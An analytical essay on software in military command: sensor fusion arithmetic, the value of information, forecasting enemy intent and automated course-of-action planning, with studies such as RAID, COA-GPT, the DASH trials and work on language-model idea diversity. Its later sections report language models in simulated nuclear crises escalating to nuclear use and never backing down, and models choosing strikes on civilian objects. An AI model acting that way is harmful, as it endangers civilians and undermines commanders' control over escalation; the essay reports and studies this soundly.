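Intelligence officers have to infer an enemy's intentions from indirect evidence, such as his doctrine, recent operations, radio traffic and reserves. Software can search far more of this material than they can, but the enemy commander may not have decided yet, and he can change his mind when he sees where the bridge is going up. CSET's summary of the same research gives "What will the enemy do?" as its example of uncertainty that nobody can fully eliminate. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to rock, paper, scissors. If a player picks at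 random, studying earlier rounds can't raise the chance of guessing the next move above one in three.

Sensors cannot establish what the brigade should try to achieve. The commander reduces that uncertainty mostly by talking to people, for instance by asking the division whether a six-hour delay would ruin the second brigade's attack. Software can estimate the consequences of each plan, but deciding how much each consequence matters is what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement.

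### How sensor fusion combines reports

Sensor fusion addresses the question of what is where now. Its basic arithmetic is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a program is searching one square of the map for a rocket launcher. Before any report comes in, the chance that the square holds one is 2 per cent. Each sensor detects a real launcher 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm over an empty square 5 per cent of the time. One sensor now reports a launcher. Writing L for a launcher and R for a report, the rule gives:

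P(L | R) = P(R | L) × P(L) / [P(R | L) × P(L) + P(R | no L) × P(no L)]

= (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

The low figure is easier to understand with 1,000 such squares. Twenty hold launchers, and the sensor finds 18 of them. It also raises false alarms over 49 of the 980 empty squares. So only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, or 27 per cent, whereas many people would expect nearer 90 per cent.

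A second sensor, of a different type, checks the same 67 squares and makes errors independently of the first. It confirms about 16 of the 18 real launchers but only two or three of the 49 false alarms. When both sensors report a launcher, the chance that one is there rises to about 87 per cent. This gain is a large part of the appeal of combining many feeds in one system, as Maven does.

The second step works only if the sensors err independently. Suppose the enemy uses inflatable launchers with heaters inside, and anything that sets off the first sensor always sets off the second. The second report will then follow the first whether or not the launcher is real, so it adds no information. The correct probability remains 27 per cent, but a program that assumes independence will still display 87 per cent.

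The two reports don't show which figure is correct. To tell, someone has to know how the sensors work and whether both reports come from one source, as when two headquarters pass on the same drone sighting. Probasco and colleagues describe a related problem, in which one platform floods the data stream with readings from a single sensor and both people and computers give those readings too much weight.

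There is experimental evidence from RAID that fusion software can beat a staff when much of the enemy is hidden. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the RAID programme from 2004 to 2008 to estimate where an enemy was in a city and what he would do next. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott, 2016) describes wargames in which experienced people played both sides and the friendly commander initially had information on only 20 to 25 per cent of the enemy. In half the games four assistants estimated where the rest were hiding, and in the other half RAID did.

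The researchers scored each estimate by drawing circles around the estimated positions and widening them until they contained half of the enemy's actual positions. A radius of 76 metres or less was enough for 60 per cent of RAID's estimates, while the same share of the staff's estimates needed up to 115 metres. A radius of 50 metres was enough for about 34 per cent of RAID's estimates and about 10 per cent of the staff's. The score leaves out the worse half of every estimate, which is a serious gap for soldiers on the street because an enemy team that nobody has located is well placed to ambush them. Kott concedes that requiring the circles to contain 60 per cent of the positions instead of 50 could change the conclusions significantly.

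Staffs also struggled with information they already had. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) reviews RAID together with another DARPA programme, in which soldiers in mock-up vehicles fought simulated battles with plentiful sensors. Commanders in that programme assessed the available information correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. They often lost track of which ground the sensors had covered, so they could mistake an unsearched wood for an empty one. More than half of their decisions were about acquiring more information.

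In the RAID games, the human staff tended to fit the enemy into a pattern they had learned and discount evidence against it. RAID lacked their experience but made smaller errors on average. Kott and colleagues infer that the information was in the data and the staff had failed to extract it. If so, software can reduce uncertainty about the enemy's location without new sensors.

### Decoys, false signals and old reports

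An enemy who expects fusion software can exploit its assumptions. If he puts out two good decoys for every real launcher, 20 of the 1,000 squares hold launchers, 40 hold decoys and 940 are empty. If each sensor responds the same way to decoys and launchers, two sensors will both report a launcher in about 16 of the squares that hold one, 32 that hold decoys and two that are empty. The chance that a launcher reported by both sensors is real is then about 32 per cent, but a program that still uses the old false-alarm rate displays 87 per cent. Adding more sensors of the same kinds only brings the true figure closer to one in three. The brigade needs a sensor that responds differently to decoys, perhaps one that measures the depth of vehicle tracks.

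Kott objects to the usual test for validating a fusion system, which is whether its estimate S′ falls within an acceptable distance δ of the true state S often enough. He writes this as P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ. The error depends on the sensors and the deceiver's skill as well as on the software, so a system that passes against a clumsy enemy may fail against a cunning one. Kott would instead compare the software's error with that of human experts who receive the same reports. This is a fairer test of the software, but it doesn't measure how wrong the picture is likely to be against a particular enemy, which is probably what a commander would most like to know.

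Armies already practise this kind of deception. Talbert cites open-source accounts of large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, where decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from the real weapons. The deceived side reportedly lost about half its force, though he cautions that the details are limited.

Spoofing, or sending false signals, works similarly. An enemy might transmit radio traffic for a headquarters that doesn't exist, or broadcast a false satellite-navigation position. The War on the Rocks essay points out that this doesn't require touching the software. A hacker has to get into a network, but someone with decoys and a transmitter only has to know what the sensors look for. The essay warns that a headquarters with too few analysts may become "very efficient at processing a corrupted picture of the battlefield".

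Even a correct report goes out of date. Suppose there was an 87 per cent chance that a launcher was at a site when the sensors reported it, and that launchers of this type have an even chance of moving in any given hour. Two hours later, the chance that the launcher is still there is 0.87 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 22 per cent. A program can make this correction if it stores the time of each sighting and somebody has entered how often launchers move. If a map marks every sighting with the same red symbol, whoever is looking at it has to make the correction. The commanders in the DARPA experiments had a similar difficulty, because they often couldn't tell whether a vehicle they had fired at was still in action.

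Confidence scores can obscure all these problems. An officer who sees "90%" beside a detection may read it as the chance that a launcher is there, when it may only measure how closely the picture resembles the program's training images, or how often the program finds launchers that really exist. In the example above, the sensor finds 90 per cent of real launchers, but after one report the chance that a launcher is there is still only 27 per cent. Scores also depend on the setting. Probasco and colleagues warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston would not necessarily perform well on Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

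One suggestion is to word forecasts more honestly. "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" sounds like knowledge of the future. A system could instead report that in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. An officer could then ask how many cases there were, which matters because nine out of ten is a much weaker basis for a forecast than 900 out of 1,000.

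### What a piece of information is worth

Reducing uncertainty helps a commander only if it can change what he does. Decision theorists therefore measure the value of information by how much it improves the choice that follows:

value of information = E[max U] − max E[U]

U is utility, a score for how good an outcome is by the commander's own standards. E is the expected value, the average over the possible situations weighted by their probabilities, and max means choosing the best available option. E[max U] is therefore the average utility if the commander learns the true situation before choosing, and max E[U] is the average utility of the best choice made without learning it.

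A commander can cross a bridge or take a detour. There is a 70 per cent chance that the bridge is free and a 30 per cent chance that the enemy holds it. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is free and −20 if the enemy holds it, while the detour is worth 4 either way. Without further information, crossing has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so the commander takes the detour and gets 4. If he knew whether the bridge was free, he would cross when it was and take the detour when it wasn't, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Knowing this is therefore worth 8.2 − 4 = 4.2.

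That figure is also the most he should give up for it, in time or in danger to scouts. If he would lose more than 4.2 by waiting for a report, he should set off on the detour at once. General Colin Powell's rougher rule, which Probasco and colleagues cite, was that a commander needs at least 40 per cent of the information but will probably decide too late if he waits for more than 70 per cent.

Now suppose that the staff, or its software, never listed the crossing as an option. The commander takes the detour whatever the scouts find, so both terms of the formula equal 4 and the information is worth nothing. A headquarters could spend heavily to become almost certain about the bridge and still gain no benefit. The value of every sensor therefore depends partly on how the staff and its software generate and discard plans.

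The value of learning the truth also depends on what the commander wants. If being late matters so much that the detour is worth 0 to him, his best choice without knowing the truth is to cross, which has an expected value of 1. Learning the truth would raise the expected value to 7, a gain of 6.

Imperfect information can still be useful. Suppose a bridge has a 70 per cent chance of being free, and a commander scores 10 for crossing a free bridge, −20 for crossing one the enemy holds, and 4 for taking a detour. Without a scout, his best choice is the detour. With a scout who is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the enemy holds the bridge, he crosses when the scout reports it free and otherwise takes the detour. His average result is then 0.63 × 10 + 0.03 × (−20) + 0.34 × 4 = 7.06, about 3.1 more than he would get without the scout. A scout who is right only 60 per cent of the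 time adds nothing, because even after he reports the bridge free, the chance that it is free is only 78 per cent, and crossing beats the detour only above 80 per cent.

A deceived scout can be worse than no scout. If the enemy hides his troops whenever he holds the bridge, the 90 per cent scout will always report the bridge free when it is held. A commander who keeps trusting that scout averages 0.58, but he could get 4 by ignoring him.

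### Forecasting an enemy who reacts

The enemy decides whether to hold the bridge, so a sufficiently accurate forecast of the enemy's intentions could be as useful as a scout's report. An old reason to doubt such forecasts is that the enemy responds to what the brigade does. In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz criticised earlier military theory for dealing only with material things and "a one-sided activity", such as building fortifications and organising an army. He argued that in war the other side also acts, and that this "living reaction" sets off an exchange that by its nature "opposes anything like a regular plan" (translation from the website Bibliomania).

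Clausewitz also wrote about friction, the accumulation of mishaps that makes simple things difficult in war. A messenger gets lost, or a lorry breaks down on the only good road. Software can allow for some of this. If past marches have run 20 per cent over schedule, a program can add 20 per cent to the next one, although it can't predict which lorry will break down. The enemy's reaction is harder to allow for, because he may deliberately choose one that the plan doesn't allow for.

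Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, applies Clausewitz to planning software in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. He takes from Clausewitz the warning that numbers leave out courage, the will to fight and the enemy's response, and that much of the information behind them is wrong. Gallitelli's main example is the body count in Vietnam. Holding territory meant little in that war, so American headquarters under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara treated the number of enemy dead as a sign of progress. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 per cent of American commanders considered it an effective measure.

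The body count was a proxy, something people measure because they can't measure what they care about. Drones and image recognition might have made the count more accurate, but they would not have shown how long the Viet Cong were prepared to go on fighting. An accurate figure might even have made the generals more confident in the wrong measure.

Gallitelli sees the same weakness in COA-GPT, an experimental Army Research Laboratory program that uses a language model to draft courses of action. Its main score adds 10 points for destroying enemy forces or seizing key terrain and subtracts 10 when friendly units retreat or are lost. The program also counts casualties on both sides. By these measures, a plan that kills many enemy soldiers may look better than one that surrounds them and forces them to surrender. The comparison with Vietnam is a little harsh, because the score also rewards terrain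 and a simulator has no officers inflating the figures to advance their careers. But Gallitelli is right that the metrics omit the enemy's will, the civilian population and the chance that reports are false. The scoring also involves a judgement about what the brigade should value, since it lets the destruction of one enemy unit cancel the loss of one friendly unit, an exchange many commanders would refuse.

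Gallitelli acknowledges that numbers are still useful. Clausewitz considered superior numbers the most common element in victory. Christopher Lawrence, an analyst Gallitelli cites, used a database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 to show that force ratios and rates of advance help to determine who wins. Gallitelli accepts such models for working out how many troops a task needs but objects to using them to predict the outcome.

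Software can also calculate some limits on what the enemy can do. A tank battalion 40 kilometres from the bridge, on roads that allow 20 kilometres an hour, can't counter-attack there for two hours, whatever its commander intends. The commander's doctrine and habits narrow the possibilities further, until he has a reason to break with them. He can make himself unpredictable by choosing at random, but then he will sometimes have to take a bad road.

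The best evidence that partial prediction helps comes from RAID's first phase. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports 18 pairs of wargames, with the same commander, mission and starting positions in both games of a pair. In one game the commander used RAID's forecasts, which looked 30 minutes ahead, and in the other he relied on four experienced staff. The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs. On average, RAID's forecasts of enemy movement had half the error of the staff's. In one game, RAID identified an enemy team on the flank as cowardly, so the commander kept advancing without reinforcing the flank, and the team never attacked.

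Eleven wins out of 18 is weak evidence by itself, since chance alone would produce at least that many about a quarter of the time. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of the difference at 81 per cent, below the usual 95. Both sides could also see every unit on the map, so RAID had to forecast the enemy's moves but not locate its units. Even so, RAID recognised only four of the enemy's nine deliberate feints, and the staff recognised three.

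These results still count against the claim that software can't predict an enemy's intent at all, because the enemy players were experienced people who could move as they liked. Kott and colleagues add that commanders in the RAID programme tended to get better battle results when the estimates of the enemy's situation and intent were more accurate. Like the imperfect scout, a forecast can be useful without being exactly right.

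Language models can also draw on an opponent's statements. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a wargame-based test of strategic reasoning, the best language model, DeepSeek R1, scored nearly 29 points below the weakest of three human groups. Newer models have long since surpassed DeepSeek R1.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three later models against one another as leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Both sides moved at the same time, and each model first had to forecast its opponent's next step on an escalation ladder, where tactical nuclear use began at 450 points and all-out nuclear war was at 1,000. In games without a deadline, the forecasts were fairly good. Claude Sonnet 4 was off by 85 points on average and GPT-5.2 by 97.

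Deadlines changed this. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns against Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini cited that record when it forecast that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, and a random accident built into the simulation turned it into all-out war. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast something milder than what happened.

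Payne's players were models rather than people, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the rest of the scenario. The failure still shows why a forecasting tool's average error can be misleading. Most turns in a crisis are quiet, and a forecaster can predict those well but miss the one that decides the outcome.

A test that could settle whether software can predict enemy intent would combine features found separately in these studies. Experienced officers would play the enemy over many games, with partial information on both sides. The software and a human staff would receive the same reports and write down probabilities for the enemy's next moves, at horizons from 30 minutes to several days. Both should be compared with a simple rule that the enemy will continue what he is doing, because that rule will often be right and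 a useful forecaster has to beat it. The enemy players in the RAID games never knew whether they were facing software or a staff. This kept the comparison fair but prevented them from trying to exploit the software, so in the new test they should be free to study it between games. If the software kept its lead after weeks of this, and commanders who used its forecasts made better decisions, the test would show that software can predict enemy intent at those horizons. If the lead disappeared as the players learned, commanders would have good reason to use software to find the enemy and calculate what he can do, but to treat its forecast of what he will do as one more opinion.

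## Whether generated plans widen or narrow the options

A forecast of what the enemy will do also affects which plans are drafted. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe the planning procedure they want to automate for the South Korean forces. The staff studies the ground and the enemy, picks the enemy courses of action that look most feasible, and builds its own plans largely around them. Suppose the software lists two enemy moves at the river, a counter-attack in the north and a withdrawal. It will draft crossings that cope with either, but the commander will have no plan for the enemy opening a dam upstream, even though nobody considered and rejected one.

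Plans can also be lost at every later step. Planning software typically encodes the mission in a form a program can use, generates candidate plans, checks them against constraints, scores them, cuts the list, ranks the rest and displays them. Which plans remain after each step depends on rules that people chose, often years earlier and for sensible reasons.

These rules are visible in COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory program whose scoring Gallitelli criticised, because Goecks and Waytowich (2024) published its instructions in *COA-GPT*. The program ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since overtaken. A better model would write better plans, but it would still need a description of the mission, a set of permitted actions and a way of scoring.

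### From the mission to the candidates

In the trial scenario, 16 friendly units face 17 enemy units across a river. In the mission statement, the researchers tell the program to cross by multiple bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective on the far side. This rules out crossing at a single bridge or bypassing the enemy. In the text-only version, the terrain consists of a river and four bridges with their coordinates, so a plan cannot use a ford or avoid a village. The researchers made these choices here, but in a headquarters the division's order would settle some of them, and whoever converts the order into data would settle others.

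In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) discuss a group that people tend to forget, the integrators who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They write about decisions on whether to go to war, but the sequence they describe would be much the same for a brigade. Developers, integrators and users agree on what the system should do before anyone builds it, and the users often can't say what they want beyond good advice. A commander who arrives three years later gets a system built to that agreement.

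One way to generate plans is to search through combinations. With three crossing sites, twelve possible starting hours and six battalions that can each take one of three roles, the brigade has 3 × 12 × 3⁶ = 26,244 possible plans, not counting options for deception. A program may not have time to wargame them all properly. A common shortcut is to start from a decent plan, try small changes and keep those that raise the score. This is efficient, but the final plan tends to be similar to the first, so a search that starts with a plan in the north may never reach one in the south.

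Simulation can test candidate plans and suggest improvements, but a plan can do well in it only if the simulation includes whatever the plan exploits. COA-GPT uses the opponent built into the computer game StarCraft II. Its ground units hold fixed positions at the crossings and fire at whatever comes within range. A feint won't draw them away from the real crossing, so a plan based on deception looks like a waste of troops. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge that this enemy is simplistic and intend to replace it with one that has intentions of its own.

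A language model drafts plans from patterns in its training text and from its users' prompts. It can describe almost any plan, but COA-GPT has to express the plan in game commands, and it has only two. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or it can engage a particular enemy unit. The researchers gave the model extracts from doctrine that include area defence, mobile defence and retrograde, the Army's term for organised movement away from the enemy, but the program has no command for withdrawing, waiting or delaying. Ordering a unit to move to where it already stands might make it hold its ground, but the unit can't wait there until noon and then advance, because it follows its first order until the battle ends or a new plan arrives.

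Models can also fail to use actions that the rules allow. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, the menu included eight ways to back down, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. None of the three models chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing. They de-escalated only by choosing less aggressive actions. There were no human players to compare them with, so their behaviour may partly reflect the role of a nuclear power's leader. Still, if a staff asked a model that behaved this way for its three best options, all three could leave out concessions even though nobody had told it to exclude them.

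### Constraints and scores

The next step removes plans that break a constraint. Some constraints are physical, such as a truck's need for fuel. Others include a margin that somebody chose, like the threshold for classing a crossing site as "passable". If the software requires every battalion to arrive with 20 per cent of its fuel, it discards a southern route that would leave one battalion with 15 per cent, although a commander might accept that in return for surprise.

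Under the American tests, a course of action must be feasible within limits of time, space and resources, suitable for the mission, acceptable in its balance of risk against advantage, and distinguishable, which means significantly different from the other plans. COA-GPT's instructions include all four tests, but the model that drafts a plan also writes the explanation of why it passes. The commander normally judges whether a plan is acceptable. The request that Goecks and Waytowich reproduce is for a single course of action, and a model that writes one plan at a time has no others to compare it with, so it cannot check whether the plan is distinguishable.

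The program then scores each plan. Retreating over a bridge loses as many points as crossing it gained, so a battalion that crosses in the north to attract attention and then withdraws gets nothing for its movement and loses points for any casualties. The feint raises the plan's score only if it leads to gains elsewhere, which it rarely will against an enemy who stays put.

Human feedback also narrowed the plans in Goecks and Waytowich's experiment. They generated five plans for each version of the program and ran each plan ten times. They note that the game is mostly deterministic, so differences in score come mainly from differences between the plans. After two rounds of feedback, the average score rose and the spread of scores shrank. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert's average. But the feedback was the same two instructions every time, and the second specified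 which unit should take the northern bridge and how most of the other units should divide, so the plans would naturally resemble one another. The spread of scores is also only a rough guide to variety, because two quite different plans can earn the same score.

### How a short list can lose an option

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of scoring and cutting. Suppose an enemy force is advancing on a port, and the software has drafted five plans. Three are variants of an attack from the north. The fourth delays the enemy until reinforcements arrive, and the fifth blockades the enemy by cutting its supply routes. The software scores each plan out of ten for speed and for the safety of the brigade's own troops, with weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for safety. The first attack scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2. In the last two columns, the staff has added a third criterion,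 avoidance of escalation, and changed the weights to 0.4 for speed, 0.3 for safety and 0.3 for escalation.

| Plan | Speed | Safety | Score on two criteria | Avoidance of escalation | Score on three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern attack A | 9 | 7 | 8.2 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Northern attack B | 9 | 6 | 7.8 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Northern attack C | 8 | 7 | 7.6 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Delay | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 7 | 6.5 |
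| Blockade | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 9 | 7.0 |

The screen has room for three plans. With two criteria, all three are small variations on the northern attack. When someone adds escalation as a third criterion, the blockade comes first, followed by attack A and the delay, so the commander sees three quite different ways to deal with the enemy. The enemy, the ground and the brigade are the same in both cases.

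A commander who sees only the first list can't correct it by adjusting the weights slightly. On two criteria, the weight for speed has to fall from 0.6 to below about 0.29 before the blockade overtakes attack A. If w is the weight for speed, attack A scores 7 + 2w, the delay 8 − 3w and the blockade 9 − 5w. The delay beats the attack only when w is below 0.2 and the blockade only when w is above 0.5, so it never comes first. Yet no other plan is both faster and safer than the delay. With weighted sums, a compromise of this kind may never rank first, whatever the weights.

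Generating more plans can make the problem worse. If the software writes thirty variants of the northern attack and all of them score above 7.5, a list of the top ten contains ten northern attacks. The delay and the blockade drop from fourth and fifth place to thirty-first and thirty-second. The software could instead keep the best plan of each kind. It would then show attack A, the delay and the blockade, even with the original two criteria. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a kind, and if a programmer grouped the delay and the blockade together as "defensive", the software would show only one of them.

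The ranking and the display finish narrowing the options. A typical screen might show each surviving plan with a map, a name and a short description, but not what the software cut or why. This completes Talbert's triage trap, and experience may not correct the rule that caused it. Müller and colleagues observe that nobody can know what would have happened if a government had decided differently about going to war. Similarly, a brigade cannot know how a discarded plan would have turned out. If the northern attack succeeds with heavy losses, the headquarters will not learn whether the blockade would have gone better.

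### What the Air Force trials counted

Staffs also have favourite plans and unspoken criteria, so none of this shows that software gives commanders fewer options than a staff does. The main evidence that software gives commanders more options comes from the series of trials at Nellis that the Air Force calls the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

The DASH-2 trial in the summer of 2025 dealt with matching weapons to targets. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the software produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the software's plans were completely viable. In one kind of mistake, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

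The Department of War gives larger numbers, reporting that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, with accuracy similar to people's. Its claim of thirty times as many options as human teams doesn't match Claude's ten against three, perhaps because the two figures come from different tools or ways of counting. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. That is encouraging for the developers, but it also means that one faulty rule had spoiled at least a fifth of the recommendations in the same way.

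A large set of generated plans may include very few different approaches. Ten aircraft, six munitions and five launch times make 300 combinations that all bomb the same target. This variety is useful to an officer assigning a weapon to that target, who can choose another aircraft if one breaks down, but the extra plans don't help a commander decide whether to bomb the target at all or to wait and watch who visits it.

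DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with more varied problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* lists an air strike, the rerouting of aircraft from a damaged base, an odd electromagnetic signal and a crippled Navy ship adrift. Henley reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans made by people, who took about 19 minutes. Colonel Ohlund said that the software could produce a plan in under a minute and that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

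If those rates hold up elsewhere, they support the advocates in one respect. A commander who receives four plans, two of them unworkable, has only two real options. Software that catches fuel and timing errors before the plans reach the commander could double that number without producing any new ideas.

However, the comparison favours the machine in several ways, most of which Ohlund himself described to Breaking Defense. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of the tools from six companies and an in-house team, whereas the 48 per cent figure is for the human planners in general. The winning tool also started from data that its vendor had cleaned up. The human planners had about 20 pages of new material to read, some of which they forgot or misremembered. Many were working on problems outside their speciality, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of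 electronic warfare. The planners also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual performance figures, and the organisers deliberately kept them under time pressure.

That last advantage could matter in a war, when problems are often unfamiliar and time is short. But Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the framework his team uses to reach an executable plan. The trial therefore left out most of the steps in which a headquarters frames its problem.

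The Air Force has since held another sprint. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that software recorded performance in real time and that the data supported the operators' favourable impressions. The release doesn't give the number of plans, the planning times or the viability rate, so readers can't tell from it whether the 2026 tools improved on those of 2025. According to the release, the experiment focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent chooses. Ohlund wants ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would test variety much better than matching weapons to targets, because good planners should disagree about them.

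### Counting ideas instead of plans

Neither the count nor the viability rate measures variety. Ten copies of one sound plan are ten plans with a viability rate of 100 per cent. A better measure begins by sorting the plans according to their main idea. Ecologists and information theorists then use a formula called the effective number, which turns unequal shares into an equivalent number of equally common kinds:

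effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of plans based on idea i, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose software produces ten plans for the river, of which eight cross in the north, one at the centre and one in the south. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective number is about 1.9. A staff that produces only three plans, one for each site, has a higher effective number, 3, because its plans are spread more evenly across the sites.

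The measure depends on who sorts the plans. It also counts a good southern plan and a foolish one the same, so viability has to be checked separately, and it leaves out any idea that neither side had.

In an exercise at the Army War College on 1 July 2025, officers on the basic course for Army strategists used Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant, to help them propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the students' final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so the students had not simply copied the software. But none of them had raised Taiwan, and Donovan's output had not mentioned it either. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and said that student proposals had left Taiwan out ever since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

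Wilcox and Metcalf attribute Donovan's failure to mention Taiwan to the way such models work. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so nothing in the input made it relevant. They conclude that no amount of prompting will produce an unforeseen insight if the model is limited. The exercise doesn't establish that conclusion. The training data of a model trained on a large share of the world's writing about China certainly included text about Taiwan, and a question such as "What else might Beijing want from this crisis?" might have brought it up, but nobody reports trying one. At Fort Polk, the executive officer had a model generate awkward questions for a staff meeting, which is a more promising way to look for omissions than asking for a policy.

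The episode counts against the idea that software will identify what a group has overlooked. The students and the software had the same papers and missed the same thing, and a person who had watched earlier classes noticed the gap. But this is one anecdote with no comparison group, and the students did no better than the software. Even advocates who expect software to generate more options would want to know whether those options differ from the ones its users come up with themselves.

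### Do language models keep having the same idea?

Researchers have measured how much generated answers vary far more thoroughly for ordinary writing tasks than for military plans. The largest study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), gave more than 70 language models a hundred open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and reported 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times. A program then turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists, and compared the lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists match, and values near 0 mean that the texts have almost nothing in common.

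When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Different companies' models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same family wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues warn that using several models together may not bring real variety if their makers trained them in overlapping ways. A headquarters that consults three vendors' models for different opinions may therefore get much the same opinion from each.

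Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think the figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues use the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, as a reference point. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Actual pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after allowing for these shared features.

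They also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent used a river, against 90.2 per cent of the answers they obtained from the original study. The newer models' other answers used dozens of different comparisons, including pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Much of this variety came from five models that often listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was only 1.86.

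If plans behave like metaphors, a model asked for one course of action will usually give the obvious one, and asking for a list will bring out stranger ideas. Whether the commander sees those ideas then depends on which ones are cut from the list. Rewording the request helps less than it appears to. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to write as a startling poet, the answers became more varied by the numerical measures, and the most common idea made up a smaller share of them. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to about 4, which could easily be chance. An officer who asks for "bold and original" plans may therefore get more varied prose but few additional ideas.

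Neither study shows that people would do better. A group of people might well choose the river too, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected most contributors had used a language model.

The strongest evidence against the claim that software finds what people miss comes from studies that compare the two. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product ideas from students and language models, and the models' ideas varied less. Variety fell sharply when the researchers replaced a single session that wrote a hundred ideas with separate sessions that wrote one each, so the gap wasn't caused by comparing one session with many students. Presumably, sessions that can't see each other's ideas tend to produce the same obvious ones. Asking for a single plan, as COA-GPT does, has the same drawback.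 Variety improved substantially when people first guided the model through an exploration of the problem, which supports dividing the work between people and software more than leaving it all to either.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models are by default more fixated than people, meaning they are more likely to stay with the kind of idea they started from. Having the model answer as a series of invented people, or personas, recovered much of the missing variety. Personas still helped when the researchers repeated the work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, so the default sameness isn't confined to older models, and it can be reduced.

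These results don't transfer directly to a headquarters. The students numbered a few hundred and came from many backgrounds, while a brigade staff is a dozen or so officers who attended the same schools, read the same manuals and work for the same colonel. Late at night, they may produce three versions of the plan the colonel favours. Software whose ideas are less varied than the students' could still widen that staff's options. Nobody seems to have measured how varied a staff's own plans are, so the more relevant comparison, between software and staff, is missing.

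Business strategy is somewhat closer to command than product ideas are. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, gave models seven common dilemmas, such as whether a company should stand out or compete as a supplier of standard goods. The models mostly recommended standing out, using technology to assist workers instead of replacing them, and planning for the long term, whatever the company's circumstances. Levina writes that across thousands of simulations the models chose the same fashionable strategies almost uniformly. This should concern a staff more than repeated metaphors, because the right answer was supposed to depend on the details. Military writing has fashions too, and a model might recommend a bold manoeuvre because officers admire bold manoeuvres in print. However, the models were choosing between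 given alternatives, so the dilemmas test how well they judge options more than how well they invent them.

Models differ on some decisions that matter in war. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models, all now old. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. These differences can widen a commander's options only if the headquarters uses more than one model, and armed forces generally prefer to buy one system and install it everywhere.

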